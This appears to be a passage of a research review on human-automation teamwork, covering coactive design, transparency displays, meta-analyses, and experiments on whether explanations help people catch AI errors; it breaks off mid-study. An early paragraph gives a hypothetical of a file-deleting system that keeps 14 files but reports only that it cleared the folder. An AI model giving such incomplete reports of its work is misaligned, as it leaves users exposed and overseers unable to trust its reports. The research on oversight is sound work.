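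The calculation depends on the goals and probabilities it uses. If the user wanted to move the files to a backup disk, and nobody included this among the possible goals, the calculation cannot identify that goal. Priors based on other people's habits may not fit this user. The system's model of the folder may also be wrong. If a program on another computer is using a file and the system has no record of this, the system will delete the file as unused. It would then have inferred the user's goal correctly but still failed through literal-minded automation.

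Giving a system more freedom to interpret orders also makes it less obedient. Wiener wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." For example, a user about to sell a computer may want every file in a folder deleted, including those in use. If the system keeps some of them and reports only that it has cleared the folder, the buyer may get the user's private data. If it reports that it kept 14 files because a program was using them, the user can close the program and delete them.

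## The view that the joint work itself is badly designed

Some researchers think all four problems arise because engineers build a machine to do a job alone and fit people around it afterwards. For example, a developer could finish the folder-clearing program first and then add a message about the files it kept, a reason for keeping them and a button to delete them.

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2010) calls the usual approach "autonomy-centered". Designers divide a task between person and machine, make the machine good enough to do its share without help, and leave the person to supervise. Drone engineers, for example, first made drones fly steadily and follow a route, then asked how much to let them do on their own, and only later considered how several drones could work with their operators.

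Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) argue in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* that automating a subtask also changes how everyone else has to coordinate. They therefore call it a myth that a machine can take over one part of a job and leave the rest unchanged, as the approach assumes. A hospital that replaces a porter with a delivery robot may discover that the porter also used to tell the nurses when the pharmacy was running late. Bradshaw and colleagues compare such machines to a colleague who does excellent work alone but cannot coordinate it with anyone else's.

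People often hide the poor design of joint work by compensating for it. Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argue in *How to make automated systems team players* that many collaborations between people and automated systems work only because the people are resourceful enough to cope with "uncommunicative and uncooperative" machines. When people fail to cope, others usually blame human error.

### What people do when they work together

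In 2004 Gary Klein, David Woods, Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman and Paul Feltovich described what a machine would need to be a "team player". They started from joint activity between people, in which what one person does depends on what another does, as in a duet or a relay race. They thought joint activity had four requirements.

One is the Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to work together. Each party gives up some short-term aims for the sake of the shared one, helps to clear up misunderstandings and warns the others before dropping out. A driver rushing somebody to hospital may turn on the hazard lights to warn other drivers that the car will not behave as they expect.

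The parties must also be able to predict each other's actions so that they can plan their own. Experienced teams learn to do this through long practice together, while organisations with high staff turnover rely on fixed procedures. Each party must also be able to redirect the others when conditions or priorities change.

Finally, they need common ground, the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share. It wears away unless people maintain it. Klein and colleagues watched an army exercise in which an important event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander still called a staff member to make sure he had noticed it, because the display could not show who had seen it. A display that followed the SAT model and showed a system's aims, reasoning and predictions perfectly would have the same limitation.

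### Ten challenges for automation

Klein and colleagues turned these requirements into ten numbered challenges for designers. Most of the ten fit under one of the four problems of feedback, transparency, explainability and literalism, although Klein and colleagues did not sort them that way.

| Problem | What the system has to do |
|---|---|
| Feedback | Make its status obvious (5); help direct people's attention to what matters without swamping them (9) |
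| Transparency | Make its intentions and next actions obvious (5); be predictable, and predict what others will do (3) |
| Explainability | Nothing directly |
| Literalism | Model the other participants' intentions (2); interpret their signals (6); negotiate goals when the situation changes (7) |
| None of the four | Enter into the basic agreement (1); accept direction (4); treat plans as tentative and open to negotiation (8); help keep down the cost of coordinating (10) |

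The fifth challenge comes closest to explainability. Klein and colleagues introduce it with pilots who wonder why the automation is doing something, but the challenge itself requires a display of the automation's targets, state, abilities and intentions. A lending program could provide such a display without explaining why it refused a particular applicant.

The list also covers only half of literalism, the half in which a system follows an order in a way that nobody wants. A system that models people's intentions is less likely to do this, but understanding the nurses' intentions would not help the hospital robot with the old map. The Basic Compact requires the parties to correct mistaken beliefs once they detect them, and the robot cannot tell that its map is out of date.

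The main reason to treat this view as more than a new name for the four problems is that some of the challenges match none of them. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, for example, the crew lacked directability, an easy way to change what the system was doing. Better feedback or a better explanation would not have given them a way to stop MCAS and keep their electric trim.

Every status message, question and correction also takes somebody's time, which is easy to overlook. A machine that coordinates constantly may be more trouble than one that does less.

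Some of the challenges conflict. A system that adapts to its operator's habits may serve that operator better but becomes harder to predict, and the operator may then be less willing to adapt to it. As a partial remedy, Klein and colleagues suggest policies, which are explicit limits on what a system may do that people can change while it is running. Policies keep the system predictable, at least in the actions they cover.

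### Observability and directability

Two years before the ten challenges appeared, Christoffersen and Woods named two characteristics that designers must build into automation from the beginning. One is observability, by which they mean showing users how the machine's present and future actions relate to the state of the process those users are managing. Observability includes much of what Norman meant by feedback, but it also covers future actions. A user with a complete log of an AI agent's last 500 actions has plenty of feedback but may still not know what the agent will do next.

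The other characteristic is directability, which Christoffersen and Woods want to be fluent. An off switch is not enough, because someone who sees a mistake coming and can only switch the machine off must either let the mistake happen or do the whole job by hand.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in a longer paper also called *Coactive Design*, add predictability as a separate requirement and apply all three in both directions, so the machine must also be able to observe, predict and direct the person. A warning from the machine counts as direction because it is meant to change what the person does. Johnson and colleagues fit eight of the ten challenges under these headings. Of the other two, they treat negotiable planning as part of the whole approach and say that they do not directly address the cost of coordination, though they point out that too much information can be as harmful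 as too little. A designer should therefore provide only as much of each property as is needed for the kinds of help the work requires.

### Coactive design step by step

To find out how much is enough, Johnson and colleagues look at interdependence, meaning the relationships through which people and machines manage what they need from each other. Some needs are hard, such as help with a load that is too heavy for the robot. Others are soft, such as being told by a colleague that it has started to rain, which isn't essential but may help the work go better. They suspect that soft interdependence often separates great teams from good ones.

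Their method works as follows:

1. Break the task into parts, and list the knowledge, skills and abilities that each part requires.
2. List the ways the team could do each part, with one member performing it and the others supporting.
3. Rate the performer as reliable, less than fully reliable, partly able or unable. Rate each supporter's help as impossible, required, useful for reliability or useful for efficiency.
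4. Choose which kinds of help to provide for, and work out what each member must be able to see, predict and direct.
5. Design displays, controls and software that meet these requirements, check how each of them affects the rest of the work, and revise.

The check in the last step is necessary because help creates new needs. For example, a blind person who uses a guide dog to get around needs a way to control where the dog goes.

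Suppose a robot has to open a door in a damaged building. Its operator is somewhere else and sees only what the robot's sensors send, half a second late. In this made-up table, the robot performs every part of the task and the operator supports it.

| Part of the task | Robot alone | Operator's help | Operator must see | Operator must be able to predict | Operator must be able to direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
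| Decide whether to open the door | Measures heat but cannot judge the danger | Required | Heat reading and camera picture | That the robot will wait for an answer | The decision, yes or no |
| Find the handle | Not fully reliable | Improves reliability | The robot's guess, marked on the picture | That it will show its guess before reaching | The position of the mark |
| Grip and turn the handle | Not fully reliable | Improves reliability | The hand and handle from any side | The next movement, shown as a preview | Each movement: change, repeat or skip it |
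| Keep its balance while walking through | Reliable | Impossible because of the delay | The robot's position and posture | The path it will take | The path, before it starts |

The table helps a designer decide where to spend money. Perfect software for recognising handles would be a waste, because the operator can correct a wrong guess in a second. Walking has to be very reliable, because nobody can help with it in time. The table also helps a designer notice questions they might otherwise miss, such as what a robot should do when its operator doesn't reply in time. In an earlier system by Terrence Fong, which Johnson and colleagues use as an example, a robot that was unsure about an obstacle sent its operator a picture, asked whether it could drive through, and decided for itself if no answer came in time. Letting the robot decide may be acceptable when the obstacle is a pile of rocks,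 but not when it is a door with a fire behind it.

The method still depends on the designers' imagination. If they think only of doors that open away from the robot, the table will not cover doors that open towards the robot. The best protection is probably to give the operator more than one way to do the same thing, even if one of them looks redundant.

### Evidence from a robotics contest

Johnson and Bradshaw belonged to a team that used coactive design in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, which DARPA held in 2013. Twenty-six teams each controlled a simulated humanoid robot over a connection with a delay of at least half a second. The robot had to walk through mud and debris, attach a hose and turn on a valve, and drive a car. DARPA limited the data that teams could send, to encourage autonomous robots. The coactive team accepted a penalty for using more data and kept its operator closely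 involved. It won with 52 of 60 points, and the runner-up scored 39.

The team had first tried to automate part of the hose task by recording a successful grasp and lift, then playing it back as a script. This failed many times. The robot could not detect whether its grip was good, and the script gave the operator no chance to check. The team then let the operator step through the script and preview each movement, but the operator still had to start again after any failure. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

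During the contest, the team ran 50 scripts in its five attempts at the hose task, and only half finished without intervention. Eight scripts failed, and the operator recovered from every failure by trying again or doing the step another way. The operator moved the robot's arms almost entirely by dragging a virtual arm on the screen. Only about one percent of arm commands controlled individual joints directly, but the team would have failed three of the five attempts without them.

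These figures are good evidence that the operator's interventions mattered, but much weaker evidence for the design method, because the teams had different programmers, operators and walking software, any of which could explain the winning margin. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a creative designer could have invented the same features without their method, but argue that the method makes success easier to repeat. They also cite their own earlier experiment, in which design choices affected performance. As they describe it, that result supports paying attention to such choices, but does not show that their tables lead designers to better ones. A direct test would give several groups of designers the same robot and task, and teach the method to only some of them.

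Recent work has applied similar ideas to language models, again without a controlled comparison. *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work* (2026) draws on practitioners' accounts and theories of common ground. It argues that stable collaboration depends on how well person and AI can build common ground, and on who has to repair misunderstandings. If an agent edits the wrong report, for example, its user may have to notice the error, explain it and check the correction, which could take more work than the agent saved.

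*Human-AI Collaboration* (Weiss, 2026) describes four patterns of work that differ in how independently the AI operates and how often it takes the initiative. In delegation, an expert hands over a well-understood task and saves time, but no longer sees how the AI produces its results. Weiss advises the expert to review at least a sample of the results. The advice is sensible, but the paper illustrates its patterns with invented examples and does not measure whether people who follow the patterns do better.

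### Whether a machine can be a teammate

Weiss writes that AI is changing from a tool into a partner, and that this changes how agency and responsibility are distributed. Several critics think the mistake begins with the word "partner".

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has long argued for powerful tools under human control. In his view, people have goals and intentions, while a computer is "just a tool (or a supertool)", and calling software an agent makes it sound human. Shneiderman (2026), in *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models*, proposes an interface where users still type requests, but buttons and menus beside the request show the available goals, styles, tones and formats. Further panels help users refine the result. People find it easier to recognise an option than to think of it, and Shneiderman expects the panels to make it clearer that the user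 is responsible for the result.

Chirag Shah and Lynda Tamine (2025) focus their criticism on responsibility. In a sentence that Shneiderman quotes, they write that the collaboration metaphor "obscures critical issues of agency, accountability, and labor". For example, if a bank describes its lending software as a member of the team, an applicant who is wrongly refused may be told that "the team" made a mistake, although only the bank and its staff can answer for it. Richter and Schwabe (2025), in *There is no AI in Team*, add that AI often works out of sight in office software, which makes it hard for a team to tell its members' own contributions from those AI has influenced.

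The objection about labour concerns people outside the team. Sarkar (2023), in *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, argues that calling AI a collaborator gives it credit that belongs to the people whose work went into it, often on exploitative terms and often in the Global South. Sarkar thinks "tool" or "instrument" is more accurate and fairer.

Shah (2025), in *Oil and Water*, goes further and argues that people and AI are fundamentally incompatible as partners. A person looking up a medical condition has a stake in the answer that the AI does not share. Shah also contrasts people, who build up understanding over time, with AI systems that respond in milliseconds and treat each exchange as separate. This contrast fits a chatbot answering a single question, but not an agent that works on a task for hours and takes corrections along the way. The point about stakes is much stronger and does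 not depend on speed.

The team designers had already answered part of this criticism. Klein and colleagues never expected machines to be equal partners. They wrote in 2004 that no existing or foreseeable automation could fully enter into the agreement that people make with each other, and that machines might one day join a team as a young child or a novice does. Bradshaw and colleagues state that only people bear responsibility for consequences and decide how much authority to give a machine. In their usage, "team player" describes how a machine should coordinate with people, as a guide dog does with its owner, and does not transfer any blame to the machine.

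They also have a reason not to treat the machine as a mere tool. People can stop noticing a good tool while they use it, but Klein and colleagues want them to keep in mind that the machine is acting. Shah made a related point in a letter to Shneiderman. He agreed that AI is a tool in the strict sense, but wrote that AI systems, unlike a hammer, change what their users believe they know and make it unclear who is accountable, because people deploy them as if they had agency.

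This reply is convincing about design but less so about responsibility, because companies that sell "AI teammates" don't have to use the word "teammate" as carefully as Klein and colleagues did. A coactive table lists who performs each part of a task but not who is responsible for the result, so an employer would have to settle that separately. The method also doesn't address Sarkar's complaint, since a perfectly observable and directable system may still depend on badly paid work.

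The two sides want many of the same things. Shneiderman asks for visible options, clear feedback and actions that are easy to reverse, which are forms of observability and directability. They differ more over initiative. If an agent halfway through booking a conference finds that the chosen date is a public holiday, Klein and colleagues would want it to raise the problem and negotiate a new goal. A control panel could offer the user other dates, but only if someone had foreseen that the date might need changing or the system raised the problem unprompted. Shneiderman's panels are still a proposal. Shah has suggested a design competition to find out who can build a search interface that is useful and measurably better for learning than a blank prompt window.

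## Does showing operators more improve their performance?

A transparent display is worth having if people make better decisions with it than without it. Researchers usually test this by giving people an automated adviser that is sometimes wrong and varying how much it shows them. They count how often people accept good advice and how often they reject bad advice, because a display may only make people more likely to accept any advice, good or bad.

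### The IMPACT experiments

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues ran such a test in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016) for IMPACT, the military project to which Chen and colleagues applied their SAT model. Participants directed several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, the software recommended plan A and offered plan B as an alternative. In three of the eight missions, plan A was wrong because of outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intent.

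Every participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The first showed only the plan. The second added the reasons for it, in a text box and a diagram with wedges for factors such as speed and coverage. The third also marked uncertainties, with faded wedges and notes such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". The percentages below come from *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017). The last column combines them for five good recommendations and three bad ones.

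| Display | Accepted plan A when it was right | Rejected plan A when it was wrong | Correct decisions in eight missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 5.5 |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 6.4 |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 6.9 |

Someone who accepted plan A every time would have got five missions right, and people with the basic display did only slightly better. The reasons helped people accept good plans and reject bad ones, while the notes on uncertainty mainly helped them reject bad ones. Neither workload nor response time increased.

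These results support transparency well, but the test conditions were favourable. The participants had received the information that made plan A wrong, and the reasons on the display were always accurate, even when the recommendation was not. If a system were acting on a false sensor reading, its operator would see reasons based on that reading.

Later experiments gave less support for showing operators more than the reasons. Bhaskara describes one by Wright and colleagues in which an agent suggested new routes for a convoy. When it gave its reason, such as a report of dense fog on the road, people accepted fewer bad suggestions. When it also said how old the report was, the improvement disappeared. The age was meant to be useful, but people apparently did not know how to interpret an hour-old report of fog. In another of Wright's experiments, participants guided soldiers and a robot along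 a route. Those who also saw predictions of how each choice would affect their supplies used more fuel than those who saw only the reasons.

Showing uncertainty also had mixed effects. *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* discusses two studies in which transparency improved decisions, but showing the agent's uncertainty may have made people trust it less and find it harder to use. After reviewing five studies, Bhaskara concluded that showing operators an agent's reasons tends to improve performance, but that showing them further information does not reliably do so.

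### Agreeing more and checking less

In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) had participants choose the best unmanned vehicle for each mission with the help of a decision aid that was sometimes wrong. Participants could check its advice with a calculator, but each check cost them money. The researchers made some decisions riskier by changing how much money depended on them.

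When more was at stake, people checked more often, rejected more of the bad advice and reported a higher workload. A more transparent display did not make their decisions more accurate or change their workload, but it reduced checking, and people no longer took longer over the riskier decisions. Loft and colleagues count this as a benefit, which is fair for this task because people were just as accurate with less checking. In a job where checking is the main protection against a rare disaster, a reduction would be worrying.

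*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports a larger experiment with a similar task. Each of 131 students judged 200 recommendations, of which 75 percent were correct. With the fuller display, they accepted more of the correct recommendations, decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the system more, but they did not reject more of the incorrect ones.

The title is still accurate, because of how researchers measure accuracy. They commonly use two quantities from signal detection theory:

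$$d'=z(H)-z(F)\qquad\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl[z(H)+z(F)\bigr]$$

*H* is the share of good recommendations that people accept, and *F* is the share of bad ones they accept. The function *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal curve. A higher *d′* means people are better at telling good recommendations from bad, and a more negative *c* means they lean more towards accepting them.

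Suppose people accept 80 percent of good advice and 40 percent of bad advice. Then *d′* is 0.84 + 0.25 = 1.09, and *c* is −0.29. If a new display raises the 80 percent to 90 and leaves the 40 percent alone, *d′* rises to 1.53 and *c* falls to −0.51. Measured by *d′*, people have become more accurate, although they catch no more of the system's errors than before. The students' results had this pattern. Accepting more good advice is a real improvement, because rejecting good advice is also a mistake, but rejecting bad advice matters more to someone who installs a human supervisor to catch errors.

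The students had enough information on their screens to catch more errors than they did. The fuller display showed a bar for each vehicle's fuel use, travel time and visibility to others, with a symbol above the bar for every condition the software had taken into account. If the map showed rain on a vehicle's route but there was no rain symbol above the bar, the software had not accounted for the rain. To notice this, a student had to compare the graphs with the map within 25 seconds. It was quicker to read the software's answer off the graphs, and many students may have done that.

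Half the students also saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. When it was only somewhat confident, they rejected more bad advice but also more good advice, so their overall accuracy did not improve. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), from the University of Western Australia, tested an explicit warning. When a participant's trust seemed inappropriate, a message told them to take their time and check the display carefully. A more transparent display again improved accuracy, decision time and workload. The message did not improve accuracy, with or without the more transparent display.

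### Licensed crews in a nuclear control room

Students judging one recommendation at a time are very different from a crew running a power station. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear plant and its control room.

Their first two experiments concerned automation of individual components. These included interlocks, which block an action under certain conditions, perhaps by keeping a valve closed while the pressure behind it is too high. They also included controllers that hold a level or temperature steady, and protections that shut equipment down. In both experiments, crews performed better with transparent displays, which showed them what these devices were doing.

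In the third experiment, the automation carried out operating procedures itself, and separate displays showed what this "agent" was doing. The benefits did not recur. Rajabiyazdi's *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* summarises the finding more starkly, saying that as the automation became more capable, operators who saw more of its workings performed worst, although their trust was better calibrated.

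The difference makes sense given what the crews were doing. In the first two experiments, they were still running the plant, so the information concerned equipment they were already working on. If an operator tries to open a valve and it will not move, for example, a sign that an interlock is holding it shut solves an immediate problem. In the third experiment, the automation was doing that work, and the crew had to follow its progress through a procedure on a separate display. This gave them another thing to monitor, and they had less work of their own that the information could help with.

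This explanation is plausible but not established, because the third experiment changed both the kind of automation and how it was displayed. A display built into the crew's usual screens might have worked better. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about extending the principle to agents. The result is uncomfortable for anyone designing AI agents, since an agent that carries out a long task is much more like the automation in the third experiment than in the first two.

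Transparency may also benefit crews in ways such experiments do not measure. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) adds that when automation fails, plant owners and regulators need to be able to trace what it did.

### Why the reviews disagree

The results are mixed, and three groups that have tried to combine the evidence came to different conclusions.

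Van de Merwe and colleagues (2022) reviewed 17 controlled experiments in safety-critical work and grouped them by whether the person responded to a system's proposals, supervised the system, or only monitored it. For the first two kinds of work, they saw a promising trend towards better performance and situation awareness, with no added workload. Their review was narrative, so it gives the direction of the results but not an average effect size.

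Sargent, Walter and Wickens (2023) included 81 studies and did calculate transparency's effects on performance, workload, trust and situation awareness. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites their work, along with the narrative reviews, as evidence that transparency can improve accuracy without slowing people down or increasing their workload.

Rajabiyazdi's doctoral research, completed in 2023, was more selective. She accepted only randomised experiments that defined transparency as disclosing information about the automation. She found 46, of which 30 had measured task performance. She combined experiments only if they had made similar changes, because adding one kind of information, such as the system's reasons, is a different treatment from adding three. In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, she combined ten studies in one such analysis and could not conclude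 that transparency improves task performance on average.

| | Van de Merwe and colleagues | Sargent and colleagues | Rajabiyazdi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies | 17 | 81 | 46 eligible, 10 in the analysis of performance |
| Method | Narrative review | Statistical, in part | Meta-analysis |
| How they grouped studies | By the person's task | Not specified, according to Rajabiyazdi | By how many kinds of information the display added |
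| Outcomes | Performance, workload, situation awareness | Performance, workload, trust, situation awareness | Task performance |
| Conclusion | Promising trend | Favourable | No reliable average benefit |

These conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Ten small experiments with different tasks could fail to establish an average benefit when there is one, because they would leave a wide margin of error around even a useful effect. A larger collection gives a more precise average, but Rajabiyazdi asks whether reviewers are comparing "apples to bananas". The average is harder to interpret if "transparency" means a list of reasons in one study and a forecast with error bars in another.

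Her analysis was also unfinished. She had not yet assessed the quality of the studies or the risk of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results and leave out null ones. Many papers had not reported their data in a form she could use. She also ran an experiment in which 24 chemical engineering students judged the condition of hydraulic parts with the help of a machine-learning model. She found no evidence that showing the students the model's rationale improved their performance, trust, workload or decisions about when to rely on the model.

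A designer needs an estimate of how a display will affect performance in the next system more than the average effect. If displays help a lot in some settings and do harm in others, a small positive average would be a poor guide to both. Rajabiyazdi concludes that there is little evidence for transparency as a general principle. This seems right, though there could still be strong evidence for particular displays in particular jobs.

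### Understanding and workload

Most of these experiments found no increase in workload, probably because the fuller displays gave people more to read but also saved them some calculation. In the vehicle-selection task, students with the basic display had to adjust each vehicle's figures for rain and other conditions themselves. The fuller display showed the figures already adjusted, and the students' workload fell.

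That saving may also be what stopped them catching more errors. A person who does the sum independently will notice when the system gets a different answer. Reading the system's sum instead helps them understand how it reached its recommendation, but gives them no second answer to compare it with. A display can therefore improve understanding and reduce workload, but people who want to check the answer must still do the sum themselves.

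Displays that do not replace any of the operator's work are more likely to be a burden, especially when the operator is busy. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (US Army, November 2025), Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested this with 24 military aviators. Each pilot had to watch warning lights, answer radio calls, keep a drifting circle on target and manage fuel, all at once. The automation estimated how busy the pilot was and either took over some tasks or suggested doing so. In half the sessions, an extra panel showed this estimate and the thresholds for acting on it, and gave the pilot some control over the system's decisions.

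The experiment by Vogl and colleagues is weak evidence that transparency adds to workload, unless the table or the scoring rules in their report are wrong. They conclude that the panel increased workload and made pilots worse at multitasking, and they recommend hiding it during demanding flying, but their figures do not support this conclusion. Pilots rated their workload at about 61 out of 100 on average both with the panel and without it. The reported increase comes mainly from scores for multitasking and for watching the lights, and under the report's scoring rules both averages were better with the panel. Vogl and colleagues also write that hiding the panel helped pilots to anticipate what would happen next, but the average score for this was 0.63 with the panel and 0.29 without it. The averages do support their statement that pilots understood the current situation somewhat better without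 the panel.

The averages give clearer evidence about handovers. Pilots understood the situation much better when the automation suggested a handover and let them decide (an average comprehension score of 0.84) than when it took or returned a task by itself (0.64). The gap was clear both with and without the panel. This supports directability, although one of the report's further statistical analyses points the other way.

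Experiments usually find that transparency doesn't increase workload, but many of them gave people one recommendation at a time and nothing else to do. In 2017 Bhaskara noted that nobody had tested whether time pressure or additional work would cancel the benefits of transparency. Workload can also stay the same because busy people ignore the additional information.

### Experiments with AI teammates and agents

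Christopher Miller recommends telling people about a system before the work starts, to avoid overloading them during it. Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, compared ways of doing this. Sixty people flew a simulated aircraft and identified targets alongside a second aircraft flown by a rule-based program. A third first read a six-page document about how the program made decisions and what it was good at. Another third had a practice round with it, and the rest did neither.

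In interviews afterwards, 23 participants said that understanding how the program made decisions helped them anticipate what it would do. Thirteen valued knowing its strengths and weaknesses, in particular that its aircraft could survive more damage. People who had read the document or practised began sending that aircraft to inspect dangerous targets earlier than the others did. The average scores were nevertheless almost the same: 1,287 with the document, 1,295 with practice and 1,275 with neither. Readers of the document tended to leave all the risky work to the program, which protected them from bad rounds but made them miss the bonus for finishing early. Most participants found the formulas for the program's priorities too complicated to use while flying. Those who had the document or practice learned more about the program and worked with it differently, but there was more than one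 way to get a good score on this task.

Experts can get more out of a display because they know what the right decision would look like. In Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, controllers thought aloud as they watched two programs direct simulated traffic. Both programs highlighted the aircraft they were taking into account. The controllers could tell that one program, Hawk, was too cautious and that the reason was the chance of a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one, although their speeds differed by only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing".

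The other program, Falcon, also displayed its complete plan for every aircraft involved. The controllers saw the advantage of this but found the display harder to follow, and one called it "a lot to interpret". Seeing more did not automatically make them trust the programs. When a program repeatedly failed to act early, they became more negative about it. These findings are preliminary, and the study did not measure whether the displays would improve controllers' decisions.

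When an AI agent operates office software, its supervisor may care less about its next step than about what it has already changed. For example, an agent asked to postpone a briefing by a day should change the calendar entry and the announcement, but not a flight that is already booked. In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) built an interface that lists what the user wants changed, what must stay as it is, and what the applications currently show. A separate program checks the screen instead of relying on the agent's report that it has finished. The interface also marks which actions the user can still reverse.

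In a controlled study by Yang and colleagues, 37 people used this interface and an ordinary chat interface. The study replayed recorded runs of the agent, so its results were the same with both. People felt more able to recover from mistakes with the new interface and trusted the agent more. Replaying the runs isolates the interface's effect on people's impressions, but it also means the study cannot show whether the interface would improve their results. The agent was no more reliable with the new interface, so the increase in trust is dangerous unless people actually had better means of correcting the agent.

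### An experiment that could settle the question

A useful experiment would test which information helps a particular kind of operator catch a particular kind of failure. Transparency, like medicine, covers too many different things for a single experiment to establish whether it works in general.

The experiment would use a realistic simulator and trained operators who have other work to do at the same time. Some crews would supervise component automation and others an agent that carries out whole procedures. Within each group, half would see the automation's activity on their usual screens and half on a separate display. This would separate the effects of the two changes that Skraaning and Jamieson made together. The experiment would also vary how busy the crews are and what the displays show, adding reasons, predictions and uncertainty one at a time.

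The choice of failures matters as much as the choice of displays. In some failures, the operator should know something that the system does not, as in the IMPACT missions. In others, the display should be wrong because the system has a bad sensor or an outdated map. The researchers would separately count the good actions that operators accepted and the bad ones they rejected, and measure how long operators took to notice each failure and whether they recovered from it. Eye tracking could help distinguish operators who read the extra information and were misled from those who never looked at it.

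Experiments should also make failures rare. The IMPACT software was wrong in 37.5 percent of missions and the students' adviser in 25 percent, so participants had good reason to stay alert. An operator whose system has worked for months does not expect an error. The first error changes that expectation, so each participant can supply only one observation, and researchers need many participants. With the usual 80 percent power and 5 percent significance level, they would need about 50 people per group to detect an improvement from 55 to 81 percent in the share who catch the failure, and about 150 per group to detect an improvement from 67 to 81 percent. Few organisations can spare that many licensed operators, so several laboratories would probably have to agree on the same displays, failures and measures and pool their results.

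## Do explanations help people notice when the system is wrong?

A doctor who reads in a model's explanation that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying can see that the model has learned a dangerous pattern. Few explanations make an error this obvious, and a plausible reason for a wrong answer may only make the answer more convincing. To test whether explanations help people catch errors, researchers have to compare performance on the same kind of cases under four conditions: the person alone, the AI alone, the person with the AI's advice, and the person with both advice and explanations.

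An experiment on explanations can easily mislead if it leaves out a necessary comparison. If it compares only people working alone with people who get both advice and explanations, any improvement may come entirely from the advice. If it does not test the AI alone, it cannot show whether the person contributed anything. Human-AI synergy is the performance of the person and AI together minus that of whichever does better alone, so a negative value means that one of them would have done better without the other.

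Suppose a bank tests its lending software on 100 past applications for which it knows the right decision. The software's advice is right for 80 of them and wrong for 20. The numbers in this table are made up.

| | Accepted right advice (of 80) | Rejected wrong advice (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer alone | – | – | 78 |
| Software alone | – | – | 80 |
| Officer with advice | 72 | 12 | 84 |
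| Officer with advice and explanations | 76 | 8 | 84 |

With explanations, the officer accepts 95 percent of the right advice instead of 90 percent, but also accepts 60 percent of the wrong advice instead of 40 percent. These changes cancel out, so accuracy stays at 84 percent and synergy at four points, but the officer catches a third fewer of the software's errors. A bank that looked only at accuracy would conclude that the explanations made no difference.

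This problem is even harder to see in accuracy figures when the software is more reliable. If its advice were right 99 percent of the time and the officer accepted and rejected advice at the same rates, explanations would raise accuracy from about 90 to 94 percent, even though the officer would still catch fewer errors than without them.

People who agree with wrong advice might have made the same mistake alone, so their agreement doesn't prove that the advice misled them. Many researchers therefore ask people for their own answer first, then show them the advice and let them change their answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, and 20 of them used this kind of procedure.

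### An AI about as good as its users

Early experiments often reported that explanations improved people's decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the AI in these experiments was much better at the task than the people. In one experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They were right 51 percent of the time on their own and about 75 percent with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87 percent of the time. Anything that makes people agree more often with such an AI will raise their scores, whether or not they understand the explanations.

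Bansal and colleagues therefore arranged for the AI to be about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. About 100 people took part in each version of each task. Those who judged reviews learned after each answer whether it was right, and earned a bonus for accuracy above 90 percent, which nobody could reach by simply following the AI.

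On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's advice and its confidence did better than either, at 89 percent. When the software also highlighted the words that had most influenced its advice, people were right 88 percent of the time, so the explanations did not make them more accurate.

For the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, much as in the bank's test. But for the book reviews, people who saw explanations did somewhat better when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes were easy to spot and spotting them made people wary.

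Bansal and colleagues tried to improve the explanations in two ways, but neither made people significantly more accurate. In one, a researcher, rather than the software, chose which phrases to highlight in the reviews. In the other, people also saw the case for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure of its first. This made them less likely to follow uncertain advice, but someone who doubts the AI's answer to a question with four possible answers still has to find the right one.

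### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offered a reason for these disappointing results. They think people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. If reading an explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task, it doesn't make checking any easier, and many people will just accept the answer.

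They tested the idea in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the way out of a maze. Each maze had four exits, only one of them correct. A simulated AI named the correct exit 80 percent of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the exit it named, and whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

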